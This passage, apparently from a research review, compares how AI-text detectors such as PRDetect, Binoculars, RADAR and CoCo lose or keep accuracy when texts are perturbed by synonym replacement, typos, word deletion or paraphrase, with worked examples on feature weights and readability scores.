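Changing the type of text reduced PRDetect's accuracy far more than substituting synonyms did. It was 73.2% accurate when trained on HC3 and tested on the news articles, and replacing 30% of the adjectives lowered this to 70.9%. The version trained on full articles was 58.5% accurate on news passages of 10 to 19 words.

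### Statistical features in 2022

In an earlier study, *Adversarial Robustness of Neural-Statistical Features in Detection of Generative Transformers*, Crothers, Japkowicz and colleagues (2022) tried to make a neural detector more robust by adding statistical features. They trained support vector machines on ten statistical features, on RoBERTa's vectors, and on both together. The machine text came from a small version of GPT-2. They then altered 200 texts with two programs, one that edited characters and one that replaced words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

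| Features | Unaltered | Characters edited | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 70.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
| RoBERTa | 78.0 | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| Both | 81.0 | 74.5 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell far below chance because the programs searched for edits that would change each classifier's prediction, so these results are worst cases. Adding statistical features to RoBERTa's vectors prevented most of this drop in accuracy. But when words were replaced, the combination was no better than the statistical features alone.

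The two statistical features with the most weight were readability scores, including the Gunning fog index:

fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text of 100 words in five sentences, with ten long words, has an index of 0.4 × (20 + 10) = 12. Replacing one short word with a long one raises the index to 12.4, while removing one full stop instead raises it to 14. The index is therefore much more sensitive to a lost full stop than to a replaced word.

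The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its neural features came from models not trained for detection, so they probably performed worse than a dedicated detector would have. All three classifiers also scored only 57 to 60% on text from GPT-3, which is close to chance.

Researchers still combine the two kinds of features. In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), a neural detector with 30 added features averaged 85.9% on an unfamiliar collection, compared with 79.6% for BERT alone. Part of the gain may come from a newer neural model, and the test involved new types of text and new generators rather than typos.

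### Stability and weight

PRDetect's robustness to synonyms and Novikova and colleagues' findings on word deletion can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Novikova and colleagues conclude that word deletion changes syntactic features less than lexical ones, but that the syntactic changes hurt the classifier's performance more. A feature's effect on the score is its shift multiplied by its weight. If a hypothetical classifier gave syntactic features a weight of 3 and lexical features a weight of 1, a syntactic shift would change the score three times as much as a lexical shift of the same size.

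| Perturbation | Syntactic shift × weight | Lexical shift × weight | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Missing words | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 2.5 |

Lexical features shift more than syntactic features in both rows. With synonyms, the large syntactic weight has little effect on the score because the syntactic features hardly move. With missing words, the syntactic shift is still smaller than the lexical one, but it causes most of the change in the score. If the weights were reversed, the score would change by 1.55 with synonyms and 2.7 with missing words. Relying on syntax therefore helps a lot against synonyms but very little against missing words.

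PRDetect's results fit this account, since synonym replacement barely changed the trees and deletion changed them a lot. They do not confirm Novikova and colleagues' importance ratios, which came from retrained classifiers and a fragile regression.

A detector's score must separate human from machine text as well as stay stable when the text is perturbed. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how far perturbations moved detectors' scores, as a fraction of the gap between human and machine text. Replacing about a fifth of the words in machine text with synonyms moved its score 0.74 of the way towards that of human text for Binoculars, a detector based on predictability. The shift was only 0.09 for RADAR, a trained neural classifier.

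The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. The share of machine texts detected fell from 74% to 30% for Binoculars and from 24% to 16% for RADAR. Binoculars was much less stable, but it still found more machine texts than RADAR after the change. Misspellings that left the texts almost intact lowered each detector's detection rate by only two percentage points.

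Shill and Nandi also perturbed the human texts, which most earlier studies had left clean. A detector that uses average log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.75 on unaltered text. The AUC fell to 0.51 when only the machine texts had words replaced with synonyms, but was 0.73 when both classes did, because the scores of both had fallen by similar amounts. Researchers who perturb only one class create a class-dependent error and may mistake its effect for a loss of information.

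### Text from newer models

Those experiments used texts collected in 2024, and nobody appears to have tested PRDetect on newer models. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained a simple classifier using 14 features and text from eight open models. It was 91.7% accurate. The same method reached 82.1% on text from Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% on text from GPT-5.4-mini.

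The type-token ratio and entropy were the most consistently useful features, and both were higher in machine text. Shuffling the type-token ratio in the training data and retraining the classifier lowered accuracy by 41 points for one of the open models. Shuffling the maximum depth of the parse tree did not lower accuracy by more than four points for any of them.

This classifier thus gives most weight to features that typos and missing words easily change. Typos tend to raise the type-token ratio, so a person's careless typing could make a text look slightly more machine-written, though Shan and colleagues did not test this. The low weight of tree depth does not contradict PRDetect, which processes the whole tree instead of a single number. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which more detailed grammatical analysis distinguished human writing from that of six models,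 but notes that researchers disagree about which features work across kinds of text.

Graph-based detectors have had mixed results with newer models. Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, trained CoCo on older machine-generated text and found it 85.8% accurate on text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 68.9% on text from GPT-5. Their own detector, which links similar sentences, reached 89.5% on the Claude text and the same 68.9% on the GPT-5 text.

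Claude Sonnet 4.6 then paraphrased both human texts and its own. CoCo's accuracy was 91.6%, yet it wrongly flagged 85% of the paraphrased human texts as machine-written. Both figures can be right only if fewer than a tenth of the test texts were human, so the accuracy mostly reflects success on machine text. Some of the flags are also defensible, because text paraphrased by a language model is partly machine-written.
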